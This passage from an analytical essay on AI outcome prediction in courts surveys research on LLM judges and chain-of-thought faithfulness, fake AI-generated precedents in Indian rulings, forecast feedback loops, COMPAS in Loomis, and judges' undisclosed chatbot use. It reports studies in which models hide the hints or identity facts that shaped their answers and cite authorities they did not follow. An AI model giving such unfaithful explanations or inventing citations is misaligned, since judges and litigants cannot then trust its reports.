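Developers may want LLMs to do the rating because advocates' time is expensive, but this would be risky. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a test of 14 AI models as markers of other models' answers. On average, the markers rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when they came with an explanation.

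### Does the stated reasoning drive the answer?

Many current LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning seems more likely to be faithful than an explanation added afterwards. Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model then changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

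In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned its influence from 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). They mentioned hints about the user's own opinion only 53.9% of the time. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), which Young followed, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model predicting a bail decision could be influenced in a similar way if the file shows that a senior judge has already refused bail to a co-accused.

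By a count of keywords, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. A judge or a litigant would normally see only the answer. Young's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same outputs gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The questions also covered many academic subjects, and few were about law.

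However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is reassuring for a complicated commercial appeal, but less so for a routine cheque case, whose outcome a strong model could probably predict without working through any steps.

In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested legal reasoning directly in seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They required the models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The researchers then kept the facts the same and replaced the authority with an unrelated one. In their example, prison staff read a detained man's medical letters without his consent. This plausibly violates the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention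 on Human Rights, but not the ban on torture in Article 3. A model that applies the named article should give different answers for the two articles.

The verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the European and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the pair of authorities. Some verdicts should not have changed, because facts that violate neither article should get the same answer for both. Sadhu and colleagues report that the gap remained when they accounted for this, and that larger models did not close it. They also found that rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in one set of European cases, so some of the verdict changes came from instability.

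In a fourth task, the models chose which of five statements of law a cited precedent supported. When the researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the surrounding text stayed the same and a careful lawyer could often have picked the right statement without the name.

The samples were small, usually 30 cases per model for each comparison, and the tests did not include the strongest models of 2026. Still, the results count against treating a correct citation as proof that the forecast follows from the cited law.

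### Changing a fact that should not matter

A court could combine these methods with the name test for bail files. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes a way to do this with real judicial documents. The researchers find the sentences that mention a legally irrelevant fact, change only that fact, and give the model each version in a separate query so that it cannot compare them.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much a fact actually affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it does. In its tests on questions designed to reveal social bias, both GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that left out a person's identity even though it had strongly affected the answer.

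Suppose a court runs 400 bail files through a system twice, changing only the applicant's name from Ramesh Sharma to Rashid Khan, and the forecast changes in 36. Because LLM outputs vary, the court should also compare two runs that use the same name but slightly different wording with the same meaning. If 12 forecasts change in that test, the name probably accounts for about 24 of the 36 changes. The court would then read the explanations for all 36 files. If none mentions the applicant's name or religion, the explanations are unfaithful in the cases where the name changed the forecast, even if they discuss the charge well.

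A good result would prove less than a bad one, because a forecast that stays the same when the name changes might still depend on the applicant's address, the police station or the quality of the lawyer's English. The court would have to test each of these separately, and it can only test the influences it thinks of.

### Precedents that do not exist

An explanation can also be false because it cites a case that doesn't exist. LLMs sometimes invent such citations, complete with party names and page numbers, and Indian judges have included some in their orders.

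In August 2025, the trial judge in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh, relied on four nonexistent decisions to dismiss the defendants' objection to a court-appointed lawyer's report on the property. The judge told the High Court that an AI tool had produced the citations and that they had been used in good faith. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won't Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, the High Court warned judges to check such material but upheld the order because it stated and applied the law correctly.

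The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). In its order of 27 February, it declared that relying on fake judgments is misconduct and "not an error in the decision making". The Court temporarily stopped the trial court from acting on the inspection report and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to help it examine the consequences.

In July the same two judges settled the general question in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), ruling that a decision relying on invented precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result. A company tribunal in Mumbai had cited six judgments in an insolvency case. Three did not exist, two were real but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted, and the sixth had the wrong name and an invented paragraph. The bank said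 that its lawyers had not cited any of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal had repeated the citations without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions.

The High Court's approach has some merit. If the law was right without the four invented cases, the decision did not need them, and starting again takes time that Indian courts do not have. In the insolvency case, the Supreme Court restarted an application that the tribunal had admitted in August 2024. But the Supreme Court's rule is easier to apply, because an appeal judge only has to look up the citations. Under the High Court's test, the judge has to work out whether the invented cases influenced the decision, which the order may not reliably show.

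The rule has not ended the problem. In October 2026, LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reported more allegedly invented judgments, this time in papers a party had filed in the Supreme Court.

Software can catch many invented citations by searching a legal database, although the Mumbai case shows that it must check the quoted paragraphs as well as the case names. It is much harder to detect that a real precedent played no part in the forecast, because the citation will pass every check.

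### Judges also write their reasons afterwards

Defenders of prediction software can reply that human judges are no better at explaining their decisions. A judge may form a view during the hearing and write the reasons a month later, and those reasons may leave out what decided the case.

In a 2016 study by Spamann and Klöhn, judges decided a case in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed. This was legally irrelevant but influenced the judges' decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) reports the same experiment with GPT-4o, which ignored sympathy and followed the law, much as law students had done. Tests of many other LLMs largely confirmed the result. A judge swayed by sympathy is unlikely to say so in the judgment, since that would invite an appeal. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a later paper by the same team, suggests that judges do not always give their real reasons in opinions,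 and perhaps not even usually.

Judges' written opinions may not show why they reached their decisions either, which is a good reply to anyone who compares software with an ideal judge. But LLMs learn to write legal reasons from those opinions, which makes the software's explanations less trustworthy. An LLM trained on them will produce a respectable legal argument for refusing bail, whatever caused the refusal.

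A judge's reasons have effects that a system's explanation does not, even if the judge thought of them after deciding. The judge signs them, lawyers will quote them in the next case, and an appeal court can overturn the decision if they are bad. They also constrain the judge's later decisions, whereas Vichara's explanation of one forecast does not constrain the next. For example, a judge who refuses Kamla Devi payment for lack of evidence will find it hard to refuse the next owner who brings some, even if the first refusal was really due to impatience.

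Software is easier to hold to account than judges in one respect, because hidden influences on its predictions should be easier to find. A court can run the same bail application through a prediction system hundreds of times in an afternoon, changing only the name, but a judge asked to decide it again would remember the first hearing. Someone with access to the system still has to run these tests, and reading the system's written explanations is not a substitute for them.

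The other difference is that a judge who cannot find a good reason for a result can change the result, whereas Vichara's sixth stage cannot send a case back to the fifth. Developers could change this design by requiring a system to write the best argument for each side before it makes a prediction, or to withhold any forecast whose explanation relies on a fact that is not in the file. Researchers could then measure whether these steps made forecasts of undecided appeals more accurate.

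## What happens to the law when outcomes are predicted from past cases?

Much of the law develops one dispute at a time, because later courts build on the reasons that judges give. Software that changes which disputes reach a judge, or what the judge expects to decide, can therefore change the law.

### Following a case and resembling one

A court follows a precedent when the reason behind it also applies to the new case. If the reason doesn't apply because the cases differ, the court distinguishes the precedent and must explain the difference and why it matters. A court with enough authority can also overrule an earlier decision, declaring it wrong.

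Suppose Kamla Devi's neighbour Mohan Lal lost twenty mango trees to the same bypass but filed a valuation of them. The High Court refused Devi's claim for lack of evidence, so the judge can distinguish her case and award Lal compensation. Software that compares texts may rate the two cases as almost identical because they share the road, the statute, the trees and most of the wording. A classifier trained on outcomes might give some weight to the word "valuation" if owners who filed one won more often, but that weight would reflect only the association. Retrieval systems such as NyayaRAG come closer to legal research because they pass similar judgments to an LLM, which can then take into account the court's reasons for refusing the earlier claim.

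Courts also give some precedents more authority than others. One Supreme Court ruling outweighs a hundred contrary High Court judgments, but a system that learns from the frequency of past outcomes needs many new decisions before its predictions reflect the ruling.

In 2013, two judges of India's Supreme Court upheld section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, which made gay sex a crime. Several of the Court's judges criticised that ruling's reasoning in a 2017 case about the right to privacy, and in 2018 five judges overruled the 2013 decision, holding that the section could not apply to consenting adults in private. A lawyer who read the 2017 opinions could see that the precedent was at risk of being overruled, but a count of the Court's past results on section 377 would have shown only the challengers' loss.

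Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges are undesirable in principle because even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would derive them from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection applies well to word-count classifiers but less easily to recent LLMs, which can at least write in the form of legal argument. In a test case published in *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 applied two South Dakota precedents and called a third case "distinguishable". It did not explain how that case differed, although a judge owes the losing side that explanation.

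### A claim no court had accepted

Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, assumes that prediction tools have ample data and work as intended, and considers mainly their use by lawyers deciding which clients to take. Alexander thinks even perfect tools could harm people with unusual claims, and the law itself, because the tools reproduce past patterns.

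The main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. No California court had decided such a case, and the statute used the words "mother" and "father". The court drew analogies from cases about non-biological parents, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and ordered Elisa to pay. Alexander doubts that software could have drawn so many analogies and expects that it would have given Emily's claim a very low chance of success, in which case a lawyer who relied on the prediction would have turned her away.

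The doubt about analogies is out of date, since the strongest LLMs of 2026 could probably write Emily's argument if given the same precedents. But a lawyer who consults a forecast wants to know whether a court will accept the argument, and when no court has accepted a similar one, the natural answer is still "probably not".

Lawyers already turn clients away like this without software. In research with two colleagues in 2014 and 2015, Alexander found that American employment lawyers had become pessimistic about discrimination claims and were moving to disputes over unpaid wages, which are easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Software could make this worse because lawyers who consult the same tool will all see the same low number for Emily's case, whereas one of fifty lawyers relying on their own judgment might be optimistic enough to take it.

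Alexander calls the effect on the legal system a "super stare decisis", after stare decisis, the practice of following precedent. The worry is that courts will receive only the kinds of claim that have already succeeded. Past decisions would then determine which cases shape the law, which is what "endogeneity" in the title means. By contrast, American law on sexual harassment developed because lawyers argued, before any court had agreed, that a ban on sex discrimination at work covered it.

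The chapter also describes the opposite possibility. A lawyer with several near-certain wins can afford to take a risky case, and good data may uncover neglected claims. Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in Florida, discovered by accident that his clients were owed wages, and built one of the busiest wage practices in the country. Software might make such discoveries less dependent on luck. Alexander regards the net effect as an open empirical question. That seems right, since the effect depends on whether lawyers use forecasts to find clients or to reject them.

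### How a 10% claim disappears

Predictions based on past cases can discourage people from bringing new ones. Suppose farmers beside new roads seek compensation for crops ruined by dust. Courts have allowed 100 of 1,000 such claims, so a system trained on the judgments gives a new claim a 10% chance of success. A successful claim is worth 200,000 rupees and costs 50,000 to bring. At 10%, the expected award is only 20,000 rupees, so a lawyer paid from the winnings declines the case. After the system is introduced, the number of farmers filing claims falls from 200 a year to two.

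Then a cheap laboratory test makes the damage easy to prove, and courts would now allow 40% of the claims if farmers brought them. The expected return would be 80,000 rupees, well above the cost, but the forecast is still 10%. Over the next five years ten farmers sue, four of them with winning cases. The road authority settles with those four, because a published win would attract more claims, and the other six lose. When the developers retrain the system, its data contain 1,006 judgments, 100 of them wins, so its forecast is 9.9%. All six judgments since the launch were losses, so they appear to confirm the forecast.

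Without the forecasts, about 1,000 farmers would have sued in those five years, and about 400 would have had winning cases. The authority might have settled with most of them, but keeping every win out of the published judgments would have been much harder.

Showing forecasts to judges adds a second feedback loop. Suppose a system and a court, working separately, agree in 80 of 100 cases. If judges see the forecast first and adopt it in half of the 20 cases where they would have disagreed, the system's measured accuracy rises to 90% without any improvement in the software. Developers will then train the system on ten outcomes that came from its own predictions. They could avoid this by training only on cases decided without a forecast, but a court that shows forecasts to every judge would soon produce no new ones.

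Fewer filings can be a benefit. If the dust claims had stayed hopeless, the forecast would have saved farmers money and spared an overloaded court 198 cases a year. But a 10% win rate does not show whether a claim is hopeless or could succeed later.

In a precedent system, one ruling from a high enough court can also break the loop by changing the law for everybody. The long challenge to section 377 began with a petition from a charity, the Naz Foundation, and Alexander expects lawyers who fight for causes to keep taking such unlikely cases. The chapter also suggests that government agencies take up neglected claims, and that developers deliberately overtrain their systems on unusual claims that succeeded. Agencies are a doubtful remedy for Indian landowners, because their opponent is usually the state. Overtraining would raise the forecasts for novel claims but make them less accurate, and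 a farmer who relied on one might lose 50,000 rupees.

*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the common assumption that software can replace a judge if it produces the same decisions. This assumption treats decisions and their justifications as the only things courts produce that matter. In the dust example, the system matched all six later judgments, but the law still did not change as it otherwise would have.

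### The same appeal before judges, students and an LLM

An LLM can also decide a case itself instead of forecasting what a court would do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, using the appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's sympathy experiment. In that appeal, which 31 American federal judges and later 91 students had already decided, a trial court has convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. He argues that the prosecution had to prove he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

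Everyone received the facts, the arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling. In half the versions, that ruling held that such proof was unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction. In the other half, it held that the proof was required, which favours reversal. The researchers also varied sympathy by making the officer either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times, using its own summaries of the longest documents because they were too long for it to process whole.

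The table gives the percentage who upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that *Judge AI* reports.

| Earlier ruling favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

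Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows the law and ignores everything else. That is fair compared with the judges, but the precedent changed how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction by only 22 percentage points. GPT-4o still upheld it about three times in four when the precedent favoured reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding. The students followed the precedent more closely than GPT-4o did. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal, which is strange but may be chance, since there were about eight judges per version. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so nobody had to follow it.

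GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its written reasons and never mentioned policy, meaning the effect of the ruling on how people behave in future. The students raised policy in 63% of their answers and the judges in 16%. Lawyers can use policy arguments to persuade a court to change a rule.

GPT-4o gave the precedent some weight when it decided the appeal, but almost none when Posner and Saran told it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 for three of the versions and 17 for the fourth. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have relied on the fact that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. This is a single test of an old model, but it matters for the Indian proposal, which asks for a prediction.

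The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used stronger models and a more ordinary dispute. Sixty-one federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Kansas capped damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, and the victim had $750,000 in such damages. In some versions, a fixed rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard required the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

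Some of the judges' departures may not be mistakes. Posner and Saran think the looser standard allows judges to weigh other connections. The judges also applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, rather than the 46% that following the expected law would have produced, perhaps because many of them thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. They were not ruling on whether the cap was valid, but they were reluctant to apply it, and in 2019, soon after they took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down for violating the right to a jury trial. GPT-5's answers showed no such reluctance.

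*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a similar rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the LLMs to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid. But precedents had little effect on them, unlike in the war crimes appeal, perhaps because that appeal depended on a disputed point that the earlier ruling answered directly. Either way, the evidence that LLMs follow rules is stronger than the evidence that they follow precedents.

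These results complicate Alexander's worry, because an LLM acting as judge would not necessarily repeat what past courts did. It would apply the rule as written, whereas a system trained on outcomes would keep avoiding the cap, as judges who dislike it have done. Neither would explain why the cap should be abolished. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions. For close cases, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

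### China's similar-case system

China has gone further than most countries in showing judges similar past cases. Its courts follow the civil law tradition, in which judges mainly apply codes and earlier judgments are not normally binding. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, traces the country's court reforms to press reports of mistakes and a lack of transparency, and to a sharp rise in the backlog.

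The Same Type Case Reference system dates from 2015. It combines a national database of judgments, software that searches them, and accountability rules that require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, *JudgeGPT*, 2025). A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record and receives comparable decisions. The software can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft the judgment. The details vary by province.

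This resembles precedent, but a common law judge who distinguishes an earlier case answers to the parties and to an appeal court, through published reasons. The Chinese system is partly meant to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and limit their discretion. FaXin, a national legal AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, goes further by alerting supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts towards the judge's performance review. Ferrari and colleagues say that this may reduce individual bias but entrenches conformity, because AI-influenced decisions become training data for later recommendations (the second loop in the dust example).

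There is little evidence about how much the reference system has changed Chinese judgments. Ferrari and colleagues do not compare sentences or awards before and after 2015, and say it is unclear how many decisions AI assists. They do cite research on System 206, a separate tool that Shanghai's courts, prosecutors and police use in criminal cases, partly to make decisions more consistent. Its benefits have been uneven, and it is used mostly in simple, high-volume cases. The database of past judgments is also incomplete, because courts do not publish everything on China's public judgment website, which holds more than 160 million documents. A judge therefore sees only the similar cases that someone uploaded.

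Even a clear rise in consistency would be hard to interpret, because judges might be treating like cases alike or avoiding the software's alerts. Researchers could test this by adding a fact that should change the result to a case file, then giving the same file to judges with and without the software. If the judges with the software missed the fact more often, the software would have made rulings more consistent but less faithful to the law.

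### Routine cases and new ones

The best defence of prediction is that consistency is a legal value. Posner and Saran note that it supports the courts' legitimacy and is fair to people who plan around the law. Most litigants would rather have a predictable judge than an inventive one, and a court that awards very different sums for neighbouring plots is not developing the law. But consistency has to mean applying the same rule, which can produce opposite results. Kamla Devi gets nothing for her trees and Mohan Lal gets paid because both had to prove their loss and only he did.

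Defenders can also say that most of the backlog raises no new legal question. Ferrari and colleagues quote an IBM account of court work in which long electronic pleadings "usually differ in only a few case-specific features" and judges repeatedly write nearly identical judgments. IBM sells software to courts, but the description fits cheque cases well. If 10,000 drawers of bounced cheques have no defence, the law loses nothing when software helps a judge reach that conclusion quickly.

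However, new law can arise in ordinary kinds of case. Emily B.'s case was a claim for child support, which an overloaded family court would very probably have classed as routine. It was new because of one fact about the parents that the statute had no word for.

Software could help by flagging cases that raise a new point. It would look for cases with few close matches in the past, or with a fact that none of the matches contain. FaXin's alert flags judges who depart from the pattern, whereas this one would tell the judge that the case itself is unusual. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cheque cases raise a new point, and the program recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 5,085 cases, of which 90 are new, and miss the other ten. A judge would have to look closely at about one case in twenty, which seems manageable. These rates are invented, and a court would have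 to measure the real ones before relying on the flags.

A court could also decide a random tenth of its cases without forecasts. Those decisions would give developers training data that their own predictions had not influenced, and would show whether judges had started to rule differently. This would not help the 198 farmers a year who never file. Someone outside the court, such as a legal aid authority, would have to pay for a few claims with a 10% forecast to find out whether the forecast was still accurate.

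## Can a party challenge a prediction it cannot inspect?

If a lawyer turns down a farmer because a system forecasts a 10% chance of winning, the farmer can look for another lawyer, but a party usually cannot choose another judge. A party whose judge has read an unfavourable forecast has to answer it, and the help they need depends on why they cannot see how the system produced it.

### Three reasons a prediction can be opaque

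Sometimes even the developers do not understand how the model works. An LLM has billions of parameters, and nobody can fully trace how they combine to predict a conviction. Publishing them would not help a defendant, and the model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its prediction. The practical remedy is to test the system, for example by changing the names in bail files to see whether the predictions change. A court can also choose a simpler system, which may lose little accuracy. In the American civil cases that Lera and colleagues studied, a version that used only basic information was almost as accurate as the full one.

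In other cases the owner keeps the workings secret. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a 2025 report by Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, gives the example of ShotSpotter, software that detects gunfire. American courts have admitted its output as evidence in 200 criminal cases, while its developers withheld the source code as a trade secret. A court can order the owner to show the system to an independent expert who must keep it confidential, and a government that buys software can require this access in the contract. If the owner refuses, the court can stop using the software.

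A party may also never learn that anyone used a prediction. Satterthwaite describes how police might find a suspect with facial recognition software and then ask a witness to pick the suspect out from photographs. If only the witness's choice reaches the trial, the defence cannot challenge the software. A rule that judges must record every prediction they see and tell both sides would fix this with almost no effort. Without that rule, parties cannot use the other remedies, because they will not ask to inspect a system they have not heard of.

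A forecast can be opaque in all these ways at once, for example if a judge types the facts into a commercial chatbot and tells nobody. Even if the judge later disclosed the conversation, the company's training data would still be secret and nobody could say exactly why the model answered as it did.

Openness could, however, make a prediction system easier to manipulate. Satterthwaite points out that LLMs are vulnerable to manipulation and that wealthy parties who are often in court could learn to exploit court software. A lender with 5,000 cheque cases a year could try different wordings of its complaint until its predicted chance of success rose, while a defendant with one case could not. This risk is a reason to let independent testers examine the system without giving everybody unlimited access to it, but not to hide a forecast from the person it concerns.

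### A cheque case with a wrong date

Meena Joshi, an invented defendant, runs a tailoring shop and gave a cloth supplier a cheque that bounced. In India, a supplier who wants to prosecute must demand payment in writing within 30 days of learning from the bank that the cheque bounced. The bank told the supplier on 3 March, and he sent the demand on 9 April, 37 days later. The prosecution should therefore fail, although he can still sue her for the money. But a court clerk typed 13 March into the case record, which makes the gap 27 days, and the system's predicted chance of conviction is 94%.

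To challenge a prediction, a party needs to know that it exists, what input the system used, how often it is wrong in similar cases and which factors most influenced it. The party also needs a chance to reply before the judge decides.

The table shows how far each kind of information would help her with two faults. One is the wrong date, and the other is a pattern the model has learned from past cases that raises the forecast for defendants without lawyers, whatever their defence. The table includes the source code because much of the argument about secret systems concerns it.

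| What she receives | Does it reveal the wrong date? | Does it reveal the penalty for having no lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a forecast exists | No | No |
| The input | Yes | No, though she can see whether it mentions a lawyer |
| Error rates for similar cases | No | Yes, if the court publishes separate rates for people without lawyers |
| The factors that mattered most | Probably, if the list includes "demand sent in time" | Only if the list is faithful |
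| The source code | No | Probably not |

The input is the easiest of these to provide and the most useful for catching clerical mistakes. Joshi does not need an expert to see that the record has 13 March where the bank's letter has 3 March. The source code would help her least, because the code of a system that learns from data mostly shows how the developers trained it.

Error rates would help the judge more than the party challenging the prediction. If forecasts above 90% were wrong in 3 cases out of 100 overall, but in 20 out of 100 when the defendant disputes a date, a judge who knew this would have good reason to open the file and read the bank's letter.

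The timing of her reply also matters. She can correct the date in one sentence before the decision, but after a conviction she has to find the money for an appeal and persuade a higher court that the record is wrong.

### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling on a secret score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

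The judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis believed the software counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men only with other men.

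Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information behind his sentence. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report. The leading opinion found a breach of due process because the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain" the information. Loomis also objected that COMPAS assessed him as a member of a group rather than as an individual, and that it took his gender into account.

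All seven Wisconsin justices ruled against him. They reasoned that Loomis, unlike Gardner, had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including that he had been arrested 12 times before, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have used other information to argue that the scores were inaccurate. The justices thought that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

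However, they restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry these limits and five warnings:

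- The company treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
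- COMPAS was meant for prison and probation staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. The warnings are weak protection. A judge who reads all five learns to be careful but not how much to discount a score of eight out of ten, because nobody had measured the error rate in Wisconsin. The court could have required that measurement before allowing the scores at sentencing.

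The justices also gave weight to the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge may have believed this, but Loomis had no way to disprove it. The reasoning is also hard to accept because the court did not need a score that changed nothing, and if the score reinforced the judge's view, as the judge also said, Loomis had good reason to ask how Northpointe had calculated it.

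Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool's accuracy. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the ruling stands in Wisconsin.

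The best defence of *Loomis* is that a defendant cannot inspect a judge's intuition either. The justices noted that many criminal justice decisions had rested on intuition or habit. If a judge privately considers the answers to 21 questions, the defendant cannot correct them. The justices' approach would also have helped Meena Joshi, because she would have seen the date, but it would not have revealed that the system penalised her for having no lawyer.

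### When a judge uses a chatbot

Later courts have had to decide what happens when a judge uses a general-purpose chatbot. A Colombian judge included a ChatGPT conversation in a ruling that ordered a health insurer to exempt an autistic child from fees and pay for the child's travel to treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed that ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) and asked whether a judge or an AI had decided the case.

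The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. But it found that the judge had not been fully transparent or responsible in using the tool. It set out twelve principles for judges, including transparency, verification, human control and not replacing human reasoning, and ordered the body that runs the judiciary to publish guidance within four months.

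The Court inferred the sequence from the text of the ruling, which gives the legal reasoning before the questions to ChatGPT. But a judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have written the ruling in the same order. The Court's main reason would also not help a judge who had read a predicted verdict before the hearing, as Justice Bagchi proposes. Such a judge would have to show in some other way that the decision was their own.

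Two more recent rulings from Argentina deal directly with undisclosed use of AI. In June 2025 a judge in the province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery in a flat. The evidence included neighbours' camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with the man and his car. The defence objected to both, and the judge rejected the objections in the fourth part of the judgment. Just above that part, the judge had left a line that translates from Spanish as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

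In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel themselves noticed a stray line in the judgment that revealed the trial judge had used AI. They annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. They did not know which chatbot the trial judge had used or what the judge had asked it, so neither they nor the parties could trace the reasoning on two essential pieces of evidence. The lead opinion added that nobody would have discovered the use of AI without the stray line.

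The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* and sent the case back to new appeal judges to decide the man's original appeal. It held that a judge's deliberation is secret and that appeal courts review the reasons in the judgment, not the tools used to produce them. The province's rules on AI still bind judges, but breaking them does not cancel a judgment unless the breach seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm.

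There are good reasons for this ruling. The new appeal judges can decide whether the footage and the expert's report were valid evidence without knowing how the trial judge drafted the answer. The word "re-edited" also suggests that the judge may only have asked the chatbot to tidy an existing text. A new trial after every such discovery would add to the backlog and make victims testify twice.

But a defendant who has to prove harm needs the judge's prompt, and only the judge has it. The tribunal's reasoning also fits predictions badly, because it grouped technological tools with the legal writing and precedents that a judge consults while deliberating. A forecast that a defendant has a 94% chance of conviction is more like the confidential report in *Gardner*, because it is information about one person that the defence has never seen. If the tribunal's reasoning covers forecasts, a judge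 in Chubut could consult one without recording it, whereas Loomis at least saw his scores.

India's Supreme Court has been stricter about invented precedents, holding that they void a decision whether or not they affected the result. Applying the same rule to undisclosed forecasts would relieve defendants of proving harm, but it would also void many sound decisions. A better rule might require the judge, once there is evidence of AI use, to give the parties the prompt and the output so they can argue about whether the AI affected the decision.

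### The right to a human judge

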